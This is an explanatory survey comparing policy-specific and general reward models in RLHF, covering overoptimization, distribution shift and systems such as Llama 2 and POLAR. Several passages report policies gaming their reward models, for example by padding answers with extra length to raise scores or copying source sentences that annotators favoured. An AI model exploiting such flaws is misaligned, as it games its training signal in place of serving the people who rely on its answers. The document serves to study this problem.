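# Policy-Specific and General Reward Models, and How Well Learned Preferences Transfer

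## What a reward model is and what it can be fitted to

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's responses. During training, its scores determine which responses the language model becomes more likely to produce. After training, developers can use it to pick the best of several answers. Researchers call the language model the policy. Developers train a policy-specific reward model on responses from the policy it will score, and usually retrain it as that policy changes. A general reward model is meant to score responses from any policy without retraining. The choice between them affects cost and quality. Most of the direct evidence on this choice dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from small experiments.

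Reward models matter most where a task has no checkable answer. A short program can check a number against an answer key, but not a letter of condolence. Even in mathematics, reference answers can be hard to obtain and verify, as Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. In such cases, developers fall back on comparisons, in which someone reads two responses and marks the better one. Training on these judgments is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although a language model now often makes the comparison instead of a person. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, trained many of their reward models on 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o.

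### From comparisons to scores

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) divides the procedure into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on human-written answers to get a starting policy. Next they collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, have annotators choose the better response in each pair, and fit a reward model to these choices. Finally, the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well.

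Annotators supply choices, while the training algorithm needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Equal scores give a 50% probability that the first response is preferred. If the first response scores 1 point higher, the probability is about 73%, because exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73. A lead of 2 points gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and the scores of two reward models do not share a scale.

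To fit the model, developers minimize the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the annotators' choices. A pair in which the preferred response leads by 1 point adds 0.31 to this loss, and a pair in which it trails by 1 point adds 1.31, so pairs in the wrong order change the scores most during training. Developers then test the model on pairs they held back. Pairwise accuracy is the share of those pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the annotators did, and random guessing gets 50%.

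Noise in the labels limits the accuracy a reward model can reach. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a large reward model to label 300,000 pairs of responses twice, first by always preferring the higher-scoring response and then by drawing each choice at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. The two sets of labels disagreed on 33.6% of the pairs, so a perfect copy of the labelling model would have matched only about 66% of the randomly drawn labels. Low accuracy can therefore mean either that the reward model is bad or that many of the pairs have similar scores.

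### Scalar reward models and judges

The oldest and simplest design is the scalar reward model, a language model with an extra output layer that yields one number per response. A pairwise reward model reads two responses together and outputs only which is better. Meta trained both kinds for the chat model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (Nie, Guan and colleagues, *CharacterFlywheel*, 2026). The team used the scalar model to guide reinforcement learning but evaluated policies with both, so that the pairwise model could reveal when a policy had merely exploited a weakness in the scalar one.

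A generative reward model, or judge, outputs its judgment as text. The simplest is an ordinary chat model prompted to compare responses. In mid-2025, Malik and colleagues tested prompted judges against dedicated reward models, mostly on picking the one correct response out of four. The best prompted judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 77.2 points and the best dedicated model 76.7, so neither design had a real lead at the time. A practical weakness of the prompted judges was that they tended to give several responses the same score when asked to rate each from 1 to 10.

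Developers can also train the judge. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a shift from prompt-writing to supervised fine-tuning and then to reinforcement learning, where the judge writes out its reasoning and is rewarded when its final verdict is right. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model which of two short stories was better. Without further training, it agreed with the reference labels 60.0% of the time. Training it to imitate a larger model's written reasoning raised this to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 83.2%.

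A judge's written reasoning deserves less trust than its verdict. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a judge to list criteria, compare two responses on each criterion and then name a winner. When they rewarded only the final choice, its accuracy rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, but the accuracy of the per-criterion comparisons meant to justify it fell from 58.62% to 54.28%.

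Scalar models and judges usually score a finished answer, whereas a process reward model scores each step of a solution. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats this as a difference in granularity.

### Picking the best sample and training the policy

The simplest use of a reward model doesn't change the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This requires generating N responses for every answer. Developers can instead do the extra sampling once and keep the winners as training examples. Nie and colleagues did this for each new version of Meta's model, keeping a winner only if its score cleared a fixed threshold.

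Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and nearly always comes with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take a response that the current policy wrote, divide its probability under the current policy by its probability under the starting model, and take the natural logarithm. The average over many responses is the divergence:

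KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y drawn from π of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the current policy and π_ref the starting model. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. Training then maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the price of drift. Malik and colleagues used β = 0.05. At that price, a response ten times as likely under the new policy as under the old one loses 0.05 × log 10, or about 0.12 points of reward. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used β = 0.0001, which makes the same drift almost free. (Their reward models need not share a scale, so the two prices are only loosely comparable.)

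The best policy under this formula is the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This shifts probability towards high-scoring responses, but a response the starting model could never write stays impossible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also gives the penalty a statistical purpose, to keep the policy near the region where the reward model was trained.

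Best-of-N sampling also shifts the distribution of answers, by a KL divergence conventionally calculated as log N − (N − 1)/N. This is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. These figures are useful for comparing best-of-N runs with each other, but poor for comparing best-of-N with reinforcement learning, which needs far more divergence to reach a similar gain.

### Overoptimization and the gold reward model

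A reward model only approximates what its labellers wanted, so training against it also reinforces responses that it wrongly scores highly. Overoptimization is training past the point where raising the reward model's score stops improving the responses. Finding that point with human labellers would take a very large number of labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by using a simulation that researchers still use.

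They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human labellers. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses from the policy, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained much smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, and optimized against the small models, called proxies. Because the gold model could score any response at no human cost, they could watch the true score and the proxy score side by side. The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as constants fitted to each proxy, the gold score followed

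best-of-N: d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constant a measures the early gain, and b measures the damage that builds up with distance. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and by twice that distance the gain is gone. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, whatever their size. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score available at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their settings.

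Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. In their theory, the achievable gain grows with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons M. Once the KL budget exceeds log M, only more comparisons increase the gain, and they do so slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about 40%. The √(log M) curve fitted the results for their smallest proxy with an R² of 0.992, but log M fitted nearly as well (0.990), so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. They reweighted and selected samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

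Raychev and colleagues trained policies on creative writing and rated them with a gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned from Reddit votes on human-written stories. One 4-billion-parameter policy learned from a trained judge of the same size. Its gold rating (an Elo rating, computed from wins and losses as in chess) rose to 803, then fell to 501 by the end of the run. A policy that learned from the untrained version of the same judge finished at 542. The first policy declined even though the trained judge had much higher static accuracy, meaning accuracy on test responses that do not change as the policy trains.

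In gold-model experiments, the gold model may itself be wrong about what people prefer. The gold model in the creative-writing study matched the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but people wrote all of those stories, and nobody checked the model against human readers on the stories the policies wrote. When a different, larger judge compared the best outputs of two training methods, the method that the gold model clearly favoured won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance.

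Overoptimization also occurs outside simulations. When scored by Meta's own reward model, version 12 of Meta's character model beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations. Earlier successful versions had won between 50% and 65%. On conversations from internal testers, version 12 won only 43.7%, and in the live test, a measure of engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues blamed overfitting to the reward model and afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning.

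### Four ways to match a policy

A reward model can match a policy in several ways. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats the distribution of the reward model's training data as the product of two others, one over prompts and one over responses given a prompt, and does the same for the data the policy produces later. Either one can change while the other stays the same. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data to be scored a distribution shift, and it is the main reason a reward model goes wrong. A reward model can also match a policy in the checkpoint (the saved model) it started from and in the date of its last update.

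Most people think of the match in responses. Responses are on-policy if they come from the current policy and off-policy if they come from anywhere else, including earlier versions of the same policy. Preference data that was on-policy when training began therefore becomes off-policy as training changes the policy. In reinforcement learning generally, off-policy evaluation means estimating how good a policy is from a different policy's data. With reward models, it means judging one policy using preferences learned from another policy's responses.

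The starting checkpoint matters because a reward model inherits skills from the language model it is built on. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which is strong at mathematics, scored 71.6 on their mathematics questions, while one built on a Llama model ten times the size scored 69.9. Researchers say two models share a lineage when they descend from the same checkpoint, but lineage is a matter of degree. Malik and colleagues treat Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B as mismatched starting points, even though both descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base.

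The prompts used to train a reward model can match or differ from those it is later used on, regardless of whether the responses come from the same model. Aouad and colleagues trained their proxies on responses from the same model the proxies later scored, but tested them only on new prompts. Many developers freeze a reward model after training it. Wolf and colleagues instead collected new preferences on the latest policy and retrained the reward model in each of four rounds. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model is updated during reinforcement learning, using responses the policy has just written.

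Real systems fall at different points on these four scales. Meta's preference models are close to the policy-specific end. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, as the chat model did, and were trained on users' conversations with the deployed model, with new data in each cycle. The match was still imperfect, because some of the responses that annotators compared came from other models in a pool or from deliberate rewrites. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, is near the general end. It used an off-the-shelf reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to score everything the policy wrote. That training was on-policy in that the policy had just generated the responses being scored, but the reward model had not been trained on them.

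The creative-writing judges are harder to classify because they matched the policies in only two of four ways. They came from the same Qwen3 family and handled the same sort of prompt, but their developers trained them only on stories written by humans and never updated them during a run. If a matched reward model does better in an experiment, any of these four factors could explain the advantage unless the researchers varied only one.

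## The case for fitting the reward model to the policy

Of the four ways to match a reward model to a policy, matching the responses has the clearest argument. A reward model learns from comparisons between responses, and nothing in its training corrects its scores on other kinds of responses. Reinforcement learning then changes what the policy writes. Those who favour policy-specific reward models conclude that a reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those in its training data, and that developers should keep collecting comparisons on the policy's current responses.

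### A reward model that measures only length

Suppose readers like answers of 200 words best, and like an answer less the further its length is from 200. Let the quality of an answer of L words be

q(L) = −((L − 200) / 50)²

An answer scores 0 at 200 words, −1 at 150 or 250, −4 at 100 or 300, and −9 at 50 or 350. Annotators choose between answers with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so they sometimes pick the lower-scoring one.

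The starting policy writes answers of 50 to 150 words. Its developers fit a reward model that is linear in length, r(L) = w · L, to comparisons between them. In this range the longer answer is always better, so w is positive and the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Training then moves the policy to answers of 250 to 350 words. Now the shorter answer is always better, but the reward model still scores the longer one higher, so it ranks every pair wrongly. Refitting on the long answers makes w negative, so the model then ranks every pair of long answers correctly but every pair of short ones wrongly.

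Pooling the two sets doesn't help, because the short answers raise w as much as the long ones lower it. The best value is zero, which gives every answer the same score. A reward model too simple to be accurate on all answers can still be accurate on the current policy's answers, but only if its developers discount the data that no longer applies.

### What unlimited data would not fix

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the general version of this argument. Write θ for the reward model's parameters (in the example, just w), π₁ for the starting policy and πᵢ for the policy after some training. Then define

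θ° = the parameters with the lowest average loss on pairs from π₁
θ* = the parameters with the lowest average loss on pairs from πᵢ

Developers need θ*, since the reward model has to score what πᵢ writes. Their comparisons come from π₁, so what they actually estimate is θ°. By the definition of θ*,

average loss of θ° on pairs from πᵢ ≥ average loss of θ* on pairs from πᵢ

The two sides are equal while πᵢ is still π₁, typically only for the first training step. Collecting more comparisons from π₁ brings the estimate closer to θ° but doesn't change the distance from θ° to θ*. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the sampling error in estimating θ°, and this bound shrinks to zero as the data grow.

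The length example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the short answers have 50, 100 or 150 words, and annotators compare each pair of lengths equally often. The best linear fit adds 3.6 points for every 50 words. For answers of 250, 300 and 350 words, the best fit subtracts 3.6 points for every 50 words. On pairs of long answers, the refitted model has an average loss of 0.08, compared with 4.75 for the original model and 0.69 for a model that gives each answer a 50% chance. A million more comparisons of short answers would only make the estimate of 3.6 more precise.

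Training passes the error on to the policy, so a policy that already writes 300 words learns to write more. Ackermann and colleagues write that the estimate of the policy gradient (the direction in which training should change the policy) is also generally inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't converge on the true gradient even with unlimited data.

This argument assumes that the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true reward. If some setting did, it would minimize the loss on both policies' pairs, and the inequality would become an equality. Statisticians call the general problem covariate shift under misspecification, where the inputs change but the rule that labels them doesn't, and the model can't express that rule. Ackermann and colleagues assume that misspecification is the normal case for human preferences, which is plausible, but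 they don't measure it.

Their proof also doesn't establish how good θ* is. It is the best fit available to that kind of reward model, but it could still rank many pairs wrongly. They correct the reward model by reweighting the old comparisons, and acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the best policy. They illustrated the mechanism with a two-dimensional toy problem that had a bumpy true reward and a reward model with only four hidden units. The reward model ranked the starting policy's samples accurately, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. A four-unit network is bound to be misspecified here, so the toy problem doesn't show how misspecified a model with billions of parameters is.

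*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* derives a similar division differently. Its bound on the total error has a term for reward shift, separate from the sampling error in prompts and responses. More preference data can improve the fit on the training distribution, while collecting data closer to the policy's responses can reduce the shift. The analysis doesn't specify how many labels to buy or when to buy them.

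### How far the policy has to move

The argument also depends on the policy actually moving. In the length example, the reward model alone can cause that move. Under the penalized objective described earlier, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β). If the starting lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 words and a standard deviation of 25, the new lengths follow a bell curve of the same width with a mean of 100 + 625 · w/β. At 3.6 points per 50 words, w is 0.072 and the mean is 100 + 45/β.

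| Penalty β | Mean length | KL divergence | Reward model's mean score | Pairs ranked correctly | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 100 | 0 | 7.2 | nearly 100% | −4.25 |
| 1 | 145 | 1.6 | 10.4 | 99.9% | −1.46 |
| 0.45 | 200 | 8 | 14.4 | 50% | −0.25 |
| 0.3 | 250 | 18 | 18.0 | 0.2% | −1.25 |
| 0.225 | 300 | 32 | 21.6 | nearly 0% | −4.25 |

When β is 1, the policy's answers are almost half again as long as they were, and the frozen reward model is still nearly always right. When β is 0.45, the policy is as good as a shift in length can make it, and the reward model is no more accurate than chance. As β falls further, the policy gets worse while its score keeps rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, true quality improves by d(2.83 − 0.5 · d), which has the same form as the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N sampling.

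Setting exactly the right penalty is an alternative to refitting. In the table, it gets the policy to 200 words even with a frozen, badly misspecified reward model, and without any new comparisons. But developers need some outside check on quality to choose β, because they can't tell from the reward model's score alone which row of the table applies to them. If they are paying annotators for that check, they may as well train on the labels.

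### Would a more flexible reward model do?

The obvious reply is to build a better reward model. With a squared term added, the reward model in the example becomes r(L) = a · L + b · L², which can express the true quality exactly. Fitted on enough comparisons from either range, it finds the same curve, which peaks at 200 words, and ranks both short and long answers correctly, so the developers never have to refit it. On this view, a reward model that fails on a new policy was too crude, and modern language models are not limited to linear functions of length.

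The reply works in the limit of unlimited data, but only if the data show the curve. The only evidence for a peak at 200 words is how often annotators pick the worse of two short answers. They prefer 50 words to 100 about 0.7% of the time, and 100 words to 150 about 4.7% of the time. The best straight line predicts 2.7% for both. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the developers therefore have to distinguish about one wrong choice for the first pair and five for the second from about three for each. If annotators never pick the worse answer, there is no evidence for the peak, because every quadratic that rises as far as 150 words fits the labels perfectly, whether it peaks at 200 words or at 2,000. Ackermann and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues before them, used labels that always favour the better answer.

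So there can still be a case for fresh comparisons without misspecification, if comparisons of short answers provide too little information about long ones. But this lack of coverage is no reason to discard old data, and the new comparisons could come from any model that writes long answers.

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) encountered something much like the length example. Their policy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their reward came from a small classifier trained to distinguish demonstrations written by GPT-5.1 from the policy's own responses, using eight features of each response, including length. The classifier also used the squares and products of these features, so it could have learned to favor a particular length. But when fitted once to the starting policy's responses, it gave positive weights to both length and length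 squared, so the reward kept rising with length, apart from interactions with other features.

When Wiliński and colleagues froze this classifier and trained the policy against it, the mean response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By then the classifier scored a demonstration above one of the policy's responses in only 7.6% of pairings. When they instead kept refitting the classifier on recent responses, length stayed near 648 tokens. This policy beat the original Qwen model in 85.8% of decided comparisons, compared with 58.1% for the policy trained against the frozen classifier.

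That is a big difference, but deleting length from the features worked almost as well. Without length, the policy's win rate was 83.7% with the frozen classifier and 84.6% with the refitted one, a gap well within the margin of error. Refitting was valuable when the reward had a weakness that the policy could exploit, and made little difference otherwise. The comparison also favors refitting somewhat, because a classifier that separates the policy from the experts has to change whenever the policy does, while a preference model's target stays the same.

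### From live labelling to batches

Developers retrained reward models on fresh responses years before anyone wrote out the derivation. At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on human choices among four samples. They warned that if the policy moved far from its starting point, the reward model "will suffer a large distributional shift". To prevent this, they sent the current policy's samples to annotators throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times after the first fit. For comparison, they also trained policies offline, using only labels on the original model's samples.

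For two simple style tasks, continuing a passage of fiction in a positive tone or with vivid description, fresh labels made no visible difference. With 5,000 labels each, the online and offline policies split the sentiment comparisons 50–50, and the online one won 52% on descriptiveness. Summarization was different. With 60,000 labels each, annotators preferred the online policy's summary for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but its results table has 64%.)

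Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks may have behaved differently because they need so little data. Earlier work had found that a language model can learn to classify sentiment from very few examples. This explanation would fit the theory, because a reward model that already captures "positive and happy" from a few thousand labels is close to well specified, and more labels would not improve it much.

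The summarization result is weaker than it looks. Each policy came from a single training run, and in the same kind of evaluation, a policy trained on 30,000 Reddit labels beat one trained on 60,000 by 60% to 40%. Ziegler and colleagues caution that the gap on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with reference summaries, could be mostly noise. The online policy had also learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Annotators still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts. The researchers suspected that annotators were using copying as a quick test of accuracy. Live labelling made quality control harder, and nobody caught this in time. Fresh labels kept the reward model close to the annotators' choices, but those choices weren't quite what the researchers wanted.

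They concluded that fully live collection was too much trouble and recommended working in batches, which meant labeling a batch of samples, fitting the reward model, freezing it while the policy trained, then sampling the new policy and repeating. Meta did this on a much larger scale for the chat version of Llama 2, released in 2023. Its annotators produced 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch held 5,561 and the last 249,356. Before each new round of tuning, Meta's team gathered preferences on the latest models because, Meta said, a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade if not exposed to this new sample distribution".

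Meta also started the Llama 2 reward models from chat-model checkpoints so that both would have the same knowledge. It worried that a reward model with different knowledge might favour made-up facts. But the reward models were less closely matched to the chat model than this rationale suggests. Each comparison was between responses from two different model variants, and Meta added public preference datasets unrelated to Llama 2. It saw no harm from these datasets and thought they might help the reward model generalize. The later reward models were more accurate, but the batches of preference data had also grown about 45-fold, so the freshness of the data can't explain all of the improvement.

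For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta collected new preference annotations in each of six rounds. The two responses to a prompt again came from different models, sometimes trained on different data mixes. For direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, Meta mainly used the newest batches because such data "conforms better to the distribution of the policy model". It trained the reward model, however, on all the preference data available at the time, except pairs whose responses were similar in quality. The reward model then picked the best of about 10 to 30 samples per prompt for the next round of fine-tuning.

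Ziegler and colleagues had also refitted their reward model on every label collected so far. This practice fits poorly with the misspecification argument, since pooling labels is what made the linear model in the example indifferent and therefore useless. It makes sense if the reward model is flexible enough and lacks only coverage. Judging by their methods, these teams seem to have expected the reward model to remain right about the old responses as they added the policy's new ones.

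### Recent practice

Reports from 2025 and 2026 show no single standard practice. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a generative reward model that favoured long answers. The developers tried training it on responses with a wider range of lengths and quality, adding adversarial examples and changing the architecture, but the bias often reappeared once reinforcement learning began. So they watched for it during training and recalibrated the reward model whenever the policy started lengthening its answers to increase its reward. They also clipped and normalized the training signal as a further safeguard.

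This is a lighter form of matching than Meta's weekly batches, because the developers intervene only when they see a particular fault. They have to know which fault to look for, and length is about the easiest to monitor. Of the earlier systems, Meta's character model still follows the older pattern, and Rufus-Air does no refitting. *The Flip Side of RLHF* applies the drift argument in full and updates the reward model at every training step.

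Developers can fit a prompted judge to the policy by changing its instructions instead of its weights. In *RARE* (2026), a judge scores each response against a rubric, a list of criteria with a fixed maximum for each, and the reward is the total divided by the highest possible total. The policy learns from differences in reward within a group of responses to the same prompt. Once every response in the group earns full marks on a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to each score, so the policy learns nothing from it. *RARE* replaces such criteria with checks on the differences that remain, and periodically revises the rubrics that many prompts share, using samples of the policy's current output. The old criterion may still be accurate, but it is no longer useful because the policy has learned to meet it, so there is reason to keep updating even a judge that makes no mistakes.

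## The case for one general reward model

The standard for a good answer doesn't depend on which model wrote it. A proof is valid or invalid whether it came from last week's checkpoint or a rival company's model. Supporters of general reward models argue that if there is a single standard, developers should build a reward model capable enough to learn it and collect data broad enough to show it.

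The squared term in the length example was a small case of this. Statisticians have worked out how far it extends.

### When a shift costs little

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, assume that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true rule, and that only the inputs change between training and use. They prove that ordinary fitting on the old data is then the best available method, up to a constant factor. With n training examples, and leaving out a logarithmic factor, the excess loss on the new inputs is about

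Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n

I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices. I_S measures how precisely the training inputs determine each parameter, and I_T measures how much an error in each parameter matters on the new inputs. The trace, Tr, adds up each parameter's contribution to the error on the new inputs. That contribution is small if the training data determine the parameter well, or if predictions on the new inputs hardly depend on it.

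In the simplest case, the model predicts a numerical rating from d independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data. If the new responses vary just as much but their mean has shifted by a distance s, the trace is s² + d. With 100 features, a shift of 5 raises the error by a quarter, and a shift of 30 raises it tenfold. Both errors still shrink to zero as labels accumulate, unlike the error from misspecification.

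The formula also shows how much more varied data helps. If developers collect responses from models varied enough that every feature varies twice as widely, the error falls to a quarter for every policy they might later score.

Ge and colleagues also show that reweighting old data, the remedy Ackermann and colleagues use, needs more data than plain fitting when the model is well specified. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces this distinction between well-specified and misspecified models to work by Shimodaira in 2000, and adds that misspecification occurs in practice. Whether to reweight therefore depends on how close reward models are to being well specified. Ge and colleagues argue that large models are expressive enough to come close, and Ackermann and colleagues assume the opposite, but neither group measured how close they are.

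The theorem also applies only when there is a lot of data. For logistic regression, which has the same form as a Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward, the required number of examples grows as d⁴(1 + r⁶), where d is the number of features and r is the size of the shift. Leaving out constants, a shift of 1 requires 20,000 comparisons with 10 features and 200 million with 100. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold may be higher than necessary. Still, reward models have billions of parameters, so the theorem supports the case for a general model in principle, but it doesn't show that any existing dataset is large enough.

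### What the comparisons have to cover

Training may fail to recover the true reward even when the reward model can express it. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. A comparison gives information about a feature's weight only if the two responses differ in that feature. If annotators never compare a response that cites its sources with one that doesn't, the data can't determine the weight on citations, however many comparisons they label.

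Training makes this worse because it favours responses with the highest estimated reward, and an undetermined weight can be high by accident. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which a policy that always picks the top-scoring response stays at least 0.1 points of reward below the best policy on average, however many comparisons are collected. If the data meet a coverage condition, scoring unfamiliar responses pessimistically makes this gap shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They suggest that regularization during policy training, usually a KL penalty, can supply some of this pessimism.

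One reward model can therefore serve many policies if it can express the true reward and if its training pairs differ in every way that matters among the responses it will score. Ackermann and colleagues note that a language model gives every possible response a probability above zero, so in a formal sense its samples cover every response. No finite dataset does, though, and the error bound for their reweighting method grows in proportion to the largest ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and under the old one. In practice, people disagree over whether developers can collect in advance the kinds of response that a policy will produce as training pushes it toward higher reward.

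### Labels, scales and audits

A developer who fits a reward model to one policy has to buy new labels for the next. A general reward model uses one set of labels for many policies, which makes careful labelling easier to afford. It also scores policies on a common scale, so developers can rank two policies on the same prompts if the model is about equally accurate on both.

Researchers can also spend months probing a widely used reward model for biases, which nobody will do for a model that its developers replace every week. But any fault they miss affects every policy trained on it. Leading reward models already have much in common. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, had the same base model or very similar training data.

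### Choosing labels by the reward model's mistakes

Liu and colleagues built the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one of which supplied the rewards for Rufus-Air. They started with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Annotators checked a small set of these using search engines and language models, but made the final decisions themselves. The researchers then tested the current reward model on the checked pairs. They retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool for each pair the model got wrong, and one for each pair it got right with 90% confidence. A group of language models labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples, and the researchers trained the reward model on these labels.

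Eight rounds of this process produced about a million pairs. The reward models from this stage then helped filter the rest automatically, leaving 26 million pairs for training.

This method can improve coverage by adding labels where the reward model is weak, regardless of where a particular policy may have moved. But the researchers could retrieve only existing pairs, so the method can't fill a gap that every public dataset shares.

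The 8-billion-parameter version built on Qwen3 averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8. This is good evidence of breadth across subjects but weaker evidence about new policies, because all seven benchmarks measure static accuracy.

### Learning to tell policies apart

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, do most of the training without preference labels. Their method, POLAR, starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solved for the reward, that formula becomes

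r(x, y) = β · log [π*(y | x) / π_init(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt

where π* is the best policy and π_init the starting one. So if developers know which policy they want, that policy and the starting one together determine the reward. Dou and colleagues take this as a reason to train a model that measures how far apart two policies are, judging by one response from each. This step is closer to an analogy than a derivation, because the formula requires a ratio of probabilities and the training task requires only recognition.

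In pre-training, one language model writes two continuations of a text, a₁ and a₂, and another writes one, b. The reward model reads the text together with two continuations at a time, and training minimizes

−log σ( r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with authorship in place of preference. The loss is low when a₂, which has the same author as a₁, scores well above b.

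The data came to 3.6 trillion tokens from 184 models: 53 open base models, 78 intermediate checkpoints of another base model, InternLM3-8B, and 53 chat models. The base models generated nearly 99% of the text. Pre-training the 7-billion-parameter reward model took 912 GPUs for 175 hours, about a hundred times the GPU-hours of one of the smaller policy-training runs. The method is therefore worth the compute only if many policies use the same reward model.

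The reward model was then trained on preferences. Annotators ranked three responses to each of 150,000 prompts. The best served as the reference, and the model learned to score the second-best above the worst. Without this step, the 1.8-billion-parameter version picked the preferred response in 66.3% of test pairs, hardly better than a simple measure of text similarity (65.5%). With it, accuracy rose to 74.0%.

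Dou and colleagues then trained four policies with reinforcement learning and averaged their scores over 20 benchmarks. The strongest rival reward model was WorldPM, which has 72 billion parameters.

| Policy | Before training | Trained with WorldPM-72B | Trained with POLAR-7B | In POLAR's pre-training pool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.36% | 49.64% | 56.33% | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.95% | 58.83% | 60.90% | yes |
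| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64.49% | 67.15% | 70.47% | yes |
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 56.49% | 60.49% | 63.18% | no, but 78 checkpoints of the base model were |

These are large gains, and POLAR-7B beat a model ten times its size on all four policies. But POLAR's pre-training data included text from three of those policies and from close relatives of the fourth. Reinforcement learning did move each policy away from the version in the pool, so the experiment tests some drift. A harder test would leave a whole model family out of the pre-training data and then train a policy from that family.

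### The reference response

POLAR can score a response only by comparing it with a reference. For policy training, Dou and colleagues supplied 1.25 million references written by GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Part of what the policy learns to aim for therefore comes from those models rather than from the reward model.

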